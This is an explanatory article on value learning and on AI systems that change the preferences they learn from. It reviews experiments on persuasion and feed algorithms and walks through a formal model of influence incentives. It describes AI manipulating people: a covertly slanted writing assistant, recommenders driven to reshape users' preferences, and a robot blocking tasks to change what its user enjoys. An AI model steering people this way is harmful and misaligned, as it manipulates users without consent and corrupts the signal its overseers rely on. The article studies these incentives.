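# Value learning when AI systems change the preferences and needs they learn from

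## What does a value learner learn, and what does it assume about people?

Value learning is the attempt to have an artificial intelligence (AI) system infer what it should pursue from people's behaviour, choices or statements. Programmers who write the objective down themselves can easily get it wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum robot is rewarded for each act of cleaning up dirt, so it earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. For other goals, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows how to write a formula over the robot's sensor readings, though most people can recognise a scrambled egg.

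Most versions of value learning take their terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions and adjusts them to collect as much reward as it can. A reward function gives a number to each situation or action, and a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer supplies the reward function, but a value learner has to estimate it from people. Researchers often use θ (theta) for the unknown part, meaning whatever in a person determines how good or bad an outcome is to them.

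### Inverse reinforcement learning

The oldest of the methods in wide use is inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as extracting the reward function that observed, optimal behaviour maximises. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains the idea with a self-driving car. The reward depends on weighted features of the drive, such as speed or the gap to the car in front, and the system infers the weights from records of human driving. It can then plan on roads where it has no human examples, which a system that only copies the driver's movements cannot do as well.

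The inference works only if behaviour reflects reward in a known way. The original version assumes that people act optimally. Later versions assume that people are "noisily expert", which means they choose an action with a probability that grows exponentially with its value, so they mostly choose good actions but occasionally choose bad ones. Both versions assume that a single reward function explains all the recorded behaviour. Suppose a woman drives briskly for a year, has a child, and then drives cautiously for a year. The algorithm returns one set of weights, somewhere between those that would fit each year, and treats the mismatch as noise.

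### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also object to this picture because it assumes that the person acts as though the robot were not there. Someone who is simply making coffee efficiently, for example, does a poor job of teaching the robot how to make it. Their paper therefore describes value learning as a game between a human and a robot in which both receive the human's reward but only the human knows θ. Such games are called assistance games.

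In their example, the robot helps a person make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then chooses to make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 to her whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ. The robot should therefore make only paperclips if it expects θ to exceed 5/9, or about 0.56.

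If her θ is 0.52 and she counts only what she makes herself, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1. But two paperclips may lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to give up 0.04 and make one of each as a signal to the robot. This incentive to teach follows from the game's payoffs and doesn't have to be added separately.

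It also fixes θ by definition. The formal statement of the game lists "static reward parameters", and θ takes its value once, before the first move. This makes the robot's task much simpler, because it only has to keep track of the current state of the world and its belief about one unchanging quantity. But it also means that a choice from long ago counts as much, as evidence about θ, as the same choice made this morning. If the person's θ was 0.8 when she made her paperclips and has dropped to 0.2 by the time the robot starts work, the robot's 90 paperclips are worth 18 to her, while 90 staples would have been worth 72.

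### Reward models and the Bradley-Terry formula

Demonstrations are hard to get for tasks that people cannot perform themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked for comparisons instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and said which clip they preferred. One neural network learned to predict these judgements. A second learned to act in ways that the first would rate highly, and its behaviour provided new clips to compare. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

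The predicting network is a reward model: a learned function that scores outcomes or answers by how much people are predicted to prefer them. To get from "I prefer this one" to a score, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that statisticians know as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

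If two chatbot answers have scores r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the predicted chance that the person picks A is exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)), or about 7.39 / 10.11, which is 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same 73% because only the difference between the scores matters, much as the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, cautions against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of how good something is.

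Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. If a person picks A over B in 90 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting score gap is the natural logarithm of 90/10, about 2.2. If she does that in the spring but picks A in only 10 of 100 comparisons in the autumn, the pooled data contain 100 choices of A out of 200, and the best-fitting gap is zero. The reward model then treats her as indifferent between the two answers, although she clearly preferred A in the spring and B in the autumn.

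Christiano and colleagues made one allowance for labels that do not fit the estimated reward. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, which accounts for slips. They also call the reward function "non-stationary", by which they mean that the network's estimate changes as comparisons come in, not that the person changes.

The same recipe, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert (2025) writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is now one of several training stages, though most preference tuning still relies on Bradley-Terry models. A chatbot's reward model usually pools many people's judgements, so a single latent score has to account for differences between people as well as changes within each person. Lambert also lists as an open question whether repeatedly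 labelling preferences changes the labellers' own preferences.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) named this shared assumption the static-preference assumption, which is that one unchanging set of preferences lies behind all the data a learner sees. In one of their interpretations of reward modelling, the system learns what a person wanted when they labelled the data and keeps serving those preferences even if the person's preferences later change.

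### What the research literature means by "values"

The term "value learning" suggests that a system learns values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined what researchers mean by "values". They reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 that treat values as a central concern and cite four much-cited papers on training AI systems with human feedback, including the one by Christiano and colleagues. Of the 94, 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 90% treat values as measurable.

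Another review, *Understanding the process of human AI value alignment*, covered 172 papers and also found that researchers often use "value alignment" imprecisely. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) adds that the usual definition, getting AI systems to act according to human intentions or values, does not specify which values, or whose, are the target.

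Smart and colleagues also report that 53% of the papers treat values as static. This figure is less reliable than the others, because the two people who read each paper agreed on this question only 51% of the time, compared with about 86% on whether a paper deals in preferences or principles. The scoring guide also counted a paper as static if it left change unexplained, so the figure combines papers that assume values are fixed with papers that don't discuss the question. And since the sample grew out of four papers on learning from human feedback, a high count for preferences was to be expected. The papers' methods are better evidence that the assumption of static values is widespread, since 87% use some form of utility maximisation, which in its standard form requires a fixed function to maximise.

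### Preferences, needs and satisfiers

To prefer A to B is to want A more than B. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, recalls a distinction between revealed preferences, which people show in their choices, and ideal preferences, which they would have if they were rational and informed. Inverse reinforcement learning and reward modelling both start from revealed preferences. Li notes that these can mislead because people may be misinformed or may have adapted their wants to their circumstances. Some wants are also gone by the next day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, opened a separate dispute about whether AI should be aligned with preferences at all.

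A need is something a person must have to avoid serious harm or to function, whether or not they want it. A sailor with scurvy needs vitamin C even if he has never heard of it and hates fruit. Theories differ on what else counts as a need.

A satisfier is a particular good, activity or arrangement that meets a need in a given place and time. For the sailor, it might be lemons, sauerkraut or a vitamin tablet. He can swap one for another, and come to prefer one, while his need for the vitamin stays the same.

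### Four explanations for one new choice

Maria orders dinner through a delivery app that learns from what she picks. For a year, she picked fish curry whenever the app offered both that and lentil stew, but tonight she picks the stew.

Perhaps she was on the phone and tapped the wrong picture, in which case the app should ignore the choice as noise. Or perhaps she has read that the restaurant's fish comes from a polluted lake. This new information has changed her mind about which dish to order, but she still wants a good dinner that will not make her ill. The app should keep its estimate of what she wants, correct its facts, and offer the fish again once the lake is clean.

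Another possibility is that Maria stopped wanting to eat animals over the winter, after long conversations with her sister, and would have done so even if she had never installed the app. Her preference has changed, and the app should presumably follow it. It is also possible that the app makes more money on lentils, and that she has grown to like the stew because the app has shown it first for two months, with the better photograph. It is much less clear what the app should do in this case, because she does want the stew, but the app that is now asking for her preference also caused it.

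The database records the same choice, lentils over fish, whichever explanation is true. More data would help rule out some explanations, since a slip seldom recurs and a question about the fish might lead Maria to mention the lake. But no record of her choices, however long, can distinguish the explanation involving her sister from the one involving the photograph, because they differ in what she would have chosen without the app. Carroll and colleagues include this comparison in their definition of influence. They argue that anyone who says a system influenced a person has to answer "relative to what?" Their answer is the inaction baseline, which is how the person's evaluations would have developed had the system done nothing. Nobody can observe this baseline for Maria, because she has the app, but an experiment that gives the app to some people and withholds it from others can estimate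 an average.

The four explanations can overlap. For example, the app might have told Maria about the lake, in which case the system caused her to get the new information. Carroll and colleagues define θ broadly, as a person's whole cognitive state, including beliefs and emotions, so in their notation the news about the lake also changes θ. A preference shift is a narrower change, in what she wants rather than in her beliefs about how to get it. The data can also change while Maria stays the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a system trained on a reward model can alter which comparisons are collected later. Similarly, an app that stops listing fish will record no more choices of fish, even if Maria would still have chosen it.

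### Stable relative to what?

A target is stable over time if θ will be the same next year as it is now. It is stable with respect to the system if θ changes only as it would have without the system. When Maria's conversations with her sister change θ, the target is unstable over time but stable with respect to the app. The reverse also happens. Suppose the app notices that she likes fish and shows her little else, so she keeps ordering it for years after she would otherwise have tired of it. Her choices look constant because of the app, but a learner built on a fixed θ would take every one of those dinners as confirmation.

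So neither a steady record nor a changing one proves whether the system has interfered with a person. What, then, would it mean for the target of value learning to be stable? It could be stable relative to the choices a person made last year, the choices they would have made without the system, or something underlying the choices, such as the need for dinner.

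## How far do preferences move, and how much can AI move them?

People sometimes change their answer to a question even when nobody has tried to change their minds. A system that learns preferences has to cope with this ordinary variation, and anyone who wants to measure AI's influence has to distinguish the variation from the effects of AI.

### The same question about a kidney

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed on eight features, including the years of life they would gain, their number of child dependents, their time on the waiting list and their past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, and participants could complete up to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session,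 with the patients and features reordered each time to make them harder to recognise. The results come from the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The 132 who finished all five took a little over eight days on average.

The researchers measured instability as how often each person departed from their usual answer. Someone who sees a comparison ten times and chooses Patient A eight times has an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% across the six comparisons. People were most consistent on the two comparisons in which seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other.

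A person who answered ten times by tossing a coin would score about 38% on average, not 50%, because the measure treats whichever answer came up more often as the usual one. On the hardest comparisons, people were therefore roughly halfway between perfect consistency and coin tossing.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two smaller studies by some of the same researchers, with similar results. The researchers recruited 30 people for the first and 82 for the second, for up to ten sessions over two weeks. On cases that divided the participants, individuals changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time. In the second study, they changed their answers 1% of the time or less on cases where nearly everyone agreed. That study also asked people to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. So slips of the finger,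 the first explanation for Maria's lentil stew, can account for only a small part of the changes.

### Is it change or noise?

None of this proves that anyone's preferences changed. The Bradley-Terry formula treats choice as partly random, so a person whose scores for the options never change will still sometimes contradict herself. If Patient A scores 1.4 points more than Patient B, she picks B about 20% of the time, and if the gap is 2.75 points, she picks B about 6% of the time. Keswani and colleagues found the same range of instability.

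They argue that the instability is more than random noise because it rises with the difficulty of the comparison, the number of features a person weighs and, more weakly, the time they take to answer. But fixed scores with some randomness would also produce more contradictions on difficult comparisons, because the scores are close. The measure also counts a contradiction within one 22-minute session the same as one from one week to the next.

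A comparison of whole patterns of choice is more informative. For each person and each session, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model that predicts the person's choices from the eight features. They then had the models from two sessions judge 10,000 random pairs of patients and scored their agreement as

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

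If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would give 50%, the score is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. Each model is based on only 60 answers, so two models of the same unchanging person would disagree somewhat. That disagreement would not grow with the time between sessions, but the scores did fall with time, with a weak correlation of −0.12.

To look for different kinds of change, the researchers divided participants into four groups, according to whether their answers and their models were more or less stable than the median. The people with steadier answers increasingly relied on whichever feature mattered most to them. They may have been tired and taking a short cut, in which case a learner should go by their earlier, more careful answers, or they may have been working out what they thought, in which case their later answers are the better guide. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone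 cannot show which explanation is right for an individual, because the data do not include the reasons for a change. If practice at answering did shape people's views, it would be an example of labelling preferences changing the labellers, a possibility that Lambert lists as an open question. The study cannot isolate that effect because it had no comparison group that answered only in the first and last sessions.

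Another group, 55 people, often contradicted themselves although their models barely changed. They weighed many features at once, which is consistent with applying a settled way of deciding to close calls. The largest group, 153 people, had unsteady answers and models, and the importance they gave to different features shifted considerably from session to session. They may have been judging each case afresh or answering partly at random. They answered faster than the group with steady models, which makes random answering somewhat more likely.

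Keswani and colleagues recommend collecting people's reasons as well as their choices, but their own data suggest that the reasons will need checking too. At the end of the last session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these ratings and the importance inferred from their choices was largest among the people with the steadiest answers, who relied on few features but claimed to have used more. The difference between the groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features instead of rating them.

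People with unstable preferences were harder to predict. For each person, the researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model, with a small neural network producing the scores, on part of that person's answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. When they trained such models on one session and tested them on later ones, the error for the unstable group grew significantly with time in three of four cases.

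A regression in the appendix to *Moral Change or Noise?* allows a rough comparison of the error from contradictory answers and the error from drift, for models trained on the first session. The unsteady group's error starts about 10 percentage points above the steady group's. It then rises by about 4 points over the later sessions, compared with about 2 for the steady group. So over a week or so, the initial contradictions added more error than the drift did. The researchers expect larger changes over longer periods, and note that medical professionals might answer differently from the laypeople they recruited.

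### A writing assistant with an opinion

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) studied an AI system that took a side, whereas nobody in the kidney studies argued for either patient. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. Two other groups had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, which suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the model argue in one group that social media is good for society, and in the other that it is bad.

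Compared with the control group, people whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue in their posts that it is good, and people whose assistant criticised it were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Some people accepted suggestions to save time, and the effect on the writing was larger among people who finished quickly. But the effect also appeared among people who spent four to six minutes on the task.

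Text that someone wrote with a machine's help is poor evidence of what they think, so the researchers then surveyed everyone on whether social media is good for society. In the control group, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. On average, the favourable assistant moved answers by 0.22 of a standard deviation, and the critical one moved them by 0.19 in the other direction. If answers followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.22 would take a person from the middle of the control group to about the 59th percentile. The survey measured stated attitudes a few minutes after the writing, and the researchers did not follow people up.

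Most participants did not notice the slant. Only 10% of those the assistant agreed with thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. If a learner asked such people whether it had influenced them, most would say it had not.

Asking people what they used to think has a similar problem. At the end of the experiment, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they had believed before writing. Assistants were assigned at random, so the groups' earlier opinions should have been about the same. But their recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation, apparently because of the assistant. A system that asked people afterwards about their original attitudes would get answers that its own suggestions had already influenced.

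### Changes of belief that lasted two months

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested whether a language model could change beliefs that are notoriously hard to shift. They had 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which gave each person tailored evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%, and the effect persisted two months later. According to the record accompanying their data, the conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that nobody had discussed and changed some of the things people said they intended to do. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, later found that such dialogues also reduce these beliefs when people think the AI is a human.

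Following up after two months, rather than surveying people in the same sitting, rules out the possibility that they were only being polite to the chatbot. But the chatbot changed their beliefs. A man who refuses a vaccine because he thinks it contains a tracking device may choose it once a chatbot persuades him that it doesn't, but he still wants the same things as before, as Maria did after she read about the polluted lake.

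It is therefore hard to infer from the durability of this effect that changes in preferences would also last. Evidence can correct a mistaken belief about what a vaccine contains, and a person who has understood the evidence has some reason to keep the corrected belief. It is less clear what would sustain a new liking for lentil stew once the app stopped promoting it.

Other experiments compare AI with human persuaders. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites one by Salvi and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information about the person. This figure doesn't measure how far opinions moved or how long the changes lasted, and a persuader can win most comparisons by small margins. For value learning, the demographic information may matter more than the comparison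 with humans, because a system that learns someone's preferences will know much more about her than her age and sex.

### Video recommendations: choices move, attitudes barely

A recommender system, the software that picks which videos or posts a user sees next, can influence people without making an argument itself. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and stocked it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the main three of their four studies, each with about 2,500 people, participants watched a first video and then chose each next one from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. A balanced version of the system recommended two videos on each side of the issue, while a slanted version recommended three that agreed with the last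 video and one that did not. Viewing sessions lasted 23 minutes on average, and the researchers measured participants' opinions roughly a week beforehand and again immediately afterward.

The slanted version lowered the liberal share of videos watched by 12 percentage points among conservatives and raised it by 6 among liberals. But a person who clicked at random would also have watched about 12 points more videos from their own side, because more of them were offered. A learner that treated these clicks as preferences would have inferred that conservatives had come to like conservative videos more, even though the change in the videos offered could explain the whole difference.

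Attitudes barely moved. The researchers scored policy opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and the three studies were large enough to reliably detect an algorithm effect of 0.02 to 0.04. Nearly all the results were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions came from the third study, where slanted recommendations moved conservatives by 0.03 and moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05, both towards more conservative views.

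A null result is more convincing when the same experiment can detect an effect where there is one. These studies could, because the choice of first video moved moderates' opinions by two or three times the smallest algorithm effect they could reliably detect. So a video could change people's opinions, but the mix of recommendations around it added little.

A fourth study tested the "rabbit hole" theory, that recommendations radicalise people by becoming steadily more extreme. Participants watched a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme. From all four studies, with 8,883 participants in total, Liu and colleagues conclude that the changes did not have the substantial effect on political attitudes that popular theories predict. They stress that watching for months or years could still have an effect, as could shorter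 exposure on a small group of especially susceptible people.

### Seven weeks with a different feed

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment on a real platform. In the summer of 2023, users of the social network X could choose between a chronological feed, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

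The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
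| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In raw numbers, 33% of the users who stayed on the chronological feed had a negative view of Ukraine's president, compared with 41% of those who switched to the algorithm. The shift was in the same direction as the algorithmic feed's content, which included more conservative posts than the chronological feed, more posts from political activists, and far fewer from news organisations. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with about 2,800 in the chronological feed.

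Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the change in opinions. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because users keep following conservative accounts they began following while the algorithm was on, and posts from those accounts then appear in their chronological feeds. By the end, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also checked what users' chronological feeds would have contained, and found that the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people they had moved to the algorithm.

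The asymmetry may have other explanations. Because the algorithm was the default, most people who had been using the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older and better educated on average. The researchers adjusted for such differences and the results held, but they acknowledge that the two groups may also differ in ways they did not measure, such as a desire for control. The algorithm may also never have changed its long-standing users much, in which case removing it would have had little to undo.

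If the researchers' explanation is right, it complicates the inaction baseline, because removing a system that has already changed whom people follow does not show what they would have been like without it. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, which Gauthier and colleagues discuss, replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one and detected no effect on political attitudes. But the participants were existing users, and the algorithm may already have changed whom they followed. To find out what people would have been like without the system, an experimenter needs people it has not yet reached, and on a popular platform there may be few of them left.

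Stronger interventions have had some effects. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, paying people to leave Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another experiment, researchers used a browser extension to move hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in X's algorithmic feed, which changed how users felt about the opposing party. X's own algorithm had no such effect in the seven-week experiment. The effect of changing a feed seems to depend heavily on which posts the change adds or removes, so neither the null nor the positive results support a general claim about how algorithms affect people.

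### From a shifted attitude to a lasting preference

The change in policy priorities on X comes closest of all these results to a preference shift. The researchers asked people to rank policy areas, which gives some indication of what they want the government to deal with first. But a feed full of posts about crime could move crime up someone's list either by making her care more about it or by convincing her that there is more of it. The second is a change of belief, which better statistics might reverse. To separate the two, an experimenter could give everyone the same reliable figures before asking for the ranking and see whether the groups still differed.

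It is also uncertain how long the effect lasts. Attitudes to policies and current news, taken together, were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative after seven weeks on the algorithm. If that shift fades once people leave the platform, a learner could wait for it to pass. If it is permanent but happens only once, the learner faces a small, fixed distortion. If it kept growing at the same pace, it would reach about 0.9 standard deviations in a year, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 81st percentile for conservatism. Such steady growth seems unlikely, because the people most open to persuasion would presumably move first, but a single survey at the end of seven weeks cannot rule out any of these paths.

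The lack of any effect on partisanship is just as hard to interpret. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary of the experiment that opinions on current issues may shift quickly while political identities take much longer than a few weeks to change. If so, short experiments will miss changes in people's most lasting attachments. Or feeds may not affect partisanship at all. An experiment would have to run for years to distinguish between these possibilities, and the platform could change its algorithm at any time during those years.

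Nearly all of this evidence on AI's influence concerns politics and public affairs, where many people have already heard the arguments and hold views that their friends and families reinforce. None of the experiments tested a private taste like Maria's liking for fish curry. Such tastes may be easier to change, because other people have little reason to argue with her about them, or harder, because she can tell from the first mouthful whether she enjoys the stew. A randomised trial of the app with new customers could find out, if the researchers then took the app away and offered everyone the same menu several months later.

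## Why would a system that learns preferences come to change them?

In the co-writing experiment, the researchers told the assistant which side to take, but a system can also come to change people's preferences without being told to. This requires only an objective that rewards satisfying people and a way to make them easier to satisfy. Maria's delivery app, for instance, could please her more often by learning which dishes she likes or by getting her to like the dishes it can always supply. Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when a system can do better on its objective by changing the person.

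### A decision process with a changeable person

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. It lists the states the world can be in, the actions open to the system, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too, and call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It has five parts:

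- S, the states the world can be in
- Θ, the cognitive states the person can be in
- A, the actions open to the system
- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the system's action
- R_θ, a reward function for each cognitive state θ, so that the same event can score differently depending on who the person has become.

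In Maria's case, T would include the chance that she will like lentil stew a little more tomorrow if the app shows it first tonight. The model treats this change in her like any other consequence of an action, such as a change in the restaurant's stock.

An MDP has only one total reward, but a DR-MDP has one for each of the person's cognitive states, and its five parts don't specify which to maximise.

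### Bob and the conspiracy content

The paper's simplest example has one state of the world, two cognitive states and two actions. Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories. At each step, the system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, or do nothing, in which case he keeps or returns to his original preferences.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
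|---|---|---|
| Bob's original preferences | +10 | −100 |
| Bob's preferences as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Bob's original preferences assign 100 to ten steps of doing nothing and −1,000 to ten steps of conspiracy content. His preferences as a conspiracy theorist assign −1,000 to doing nothing and 1,000 to the content. Each set covers all ten steps, including those at which Bob would hold the other set, so the original Bob does not want conspiracy content even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist.

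Carroll and colleagues call a problem like this normatively ambiguous, meaning no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. If both versions of Bob had preferred the same policy, the designer could have chosen it.

### Judging each step by the preferences of the moment

One apparently fair solution is to judge each step by the preferences Bob holds at that step, since he is the one living through it. This objective is called real-time reward, and is one of eight that the paper compares. If θ_t is Bob's cognitive state at step t, and the system plans over H steps (its horizon), the total is

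U_RT = R_θ0(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_θ1(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_θH−1(s_H−1, a_H−1, s_H)

The first showing of conspiracy content scores −100, because Bob still has his original preferences. Every later showing scores 100, because he has become a conspiracy theorist.

| Steps | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| 3 | 30 | −100 + 200 = 100 |
| 10 | 100 | −100 + 900 = 800 |

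Over H steps, the system earns 10H by doing nothing and 100H − 200 by showing Bob the conspiracy content, so showing the content earns more whenever H is at least 3. Waiting lowers the total. Over ten steps, the system earns 800 if it shows him the content from the start, but 710 if it leaves him alone for the first step.

Under the inaction baseline in this example, Bob keeps his original preferences at every step. A policy influences him if it makes any sequence of his cognitive states more or less likely than it would be under inaction. This condition is written P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop), where ξ^θ is the sequence, π is the system's policy and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. If doing nothing scored 0 instead of 10, the two policies would tie at 0 over two steps,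 and there would be no influence incentive because one optimal policy would leave Bob alone.

Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come close to maximising real-time reward. These systems usually count a click as reward when it happens, and the click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training favours whichever sequences of recommendations bring more clicks, and some of those sequences may work by changing the user's preferences, even if the system doesn't represent the user's beliefs.

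A system can also change preferences without persuading anyone. In another of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make soup in a version of the game *Overcooked*. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and people come to enjoy whichever job they do. Someone who likes only handling onions therefore gets three enjoyable moments per soup, compared with one for someone who likes only delivering plates. So a robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions. This incentive is small compared with the 25 points for a finished soup, and the example assumes that delays carry no penalty. If blocking made the team finish even one fewer soup, the robot would need about a dozen more soups to make up the loss.

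A designer can turn the problem back into an ordinary MDP by including θ in the description of the world and using one reward function that depends on it. But if showing Maria the stew changes her θ, the designer still has to decide whether to score the dish by her old θ or her new one. Carroll and colleagues argue that this approach either amounts to real-time reward, when the designer always uses the current θ, or leaves the question open.

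Real-time reward can favor influencing a person who would rather be left alone both before and after the influence. Suppose a person rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. After being influenced, they rate being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50, while influencing them nine times and then stopping earns 185, because they rate both options higher once they have changed. The higher total means a happier person only if a score of 20 from the changed person reflects more satisfaction than a score of 5 from the original one, and nothing in the learning process guarantees that the two use the same scale.

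### Long horizons

The paper proves a more general result for problems with a finite number of states and two reward functions. In these problems, every action has a certain outcome, a particular action changes the person from θ_0 to θ_1, and the change is permanent. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the very long run, starting from state s of the world and state θ of the person:

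r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (h → ∞) of (1/h) × U_RT over the first h steps

Let s′ be the state of the world just after the change, and let π_0 stand for any policy that never causes it. If some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s′, θ_1) − max r̄(π_0, s_0, θ_0) > ε

for some positive ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon. In words, if the system can earn more per step from the changed person than it ever could from the original one, then for a long enough plan every optimal policy changes the person.

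In the proof, the system takes a limited number of steps to reach the point where it can change the person, and its total loss during those steps is fixed. Afterwards, it gains more than ε per step on average, so its total gain eventually exceeds that loss.

Bob's case does not quite fit the theorem because he recovers when the system leaves him alone. Suppose instead that he never recovered, and that the original Bob rated the first showing at −10,000 rather than −100. The system would get 100 per step from the changed Bob and 10 from the original, so showing the content would give a higher total from the 113th step onwards. A system that made ten recommendations a day would reach that step in under two weeks. No finite one-off penalty would protect Bob from a system that planned far enough ahead.

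The theorem gives a reason to expect an influence incentive only if the change makes Bob's preferences easier to satisfy in the long run.

### Why not plan only one step ahead?

Making a system short-sighted can remove an influence incentive, but it can also create one. With a horizon of two steps or fewer, the best policy leaves the original Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues show the opposite effect with an example about clickbait.

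In their example, clickbait earns more reward than ordinary news at first, but the user then becomes disillusioned and everything earns less. Suppose a trusting reader gives 8 points for clickbait and 5 for a news story, while a disillusioned reader gives 1 for a news story and nothing for clickbait. A system that maximizes only its next reward shows the clickbait first, because 8 is more than 5. The reader becomes disillusioned, so the system shows news for the next nine steps at 1 point each. It earns 17 points over the ten steps, compared with 50 if it had shown only news.

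Looking two steps ahead is enough to prevent this if the system replans after every step. Its best plan is always to show news now and clickbait next, which is worth 13, so it keeps showing news and never shows the clickbait. But if the system plans for a fixed end to the interaction, its best policy is to show news until the last step and then show clickbait, since it loses nothing when the reader stops trusting it afterwards.

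Lengthening the horizon can affect influence in three ways:

- It gives the system time for more kinds of influence. A system that trains on ten-step interactions cannot practise a form of influence that takes twenty.
- It gives the benefits of influence more time to exceed the costs, as in Bob's case.
- It brings later harms into the total, as in the clickbait example.

All three effects can appear in a single problem. In one of the paper's constructed examples, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Trying to influence the person cannot succeed within the first step, and gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps. The reward is then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero.

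| Horizon | Do nothing | Influence | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | −20 | Do nothing |
| 5 steps | 5 | 4 | Do nothing |
| 6 steps | 6 | 10 | Influence |
| 15 steps | 15 | 19 | Influence |
| 16 steps | 16 | 15 | Do nothing |

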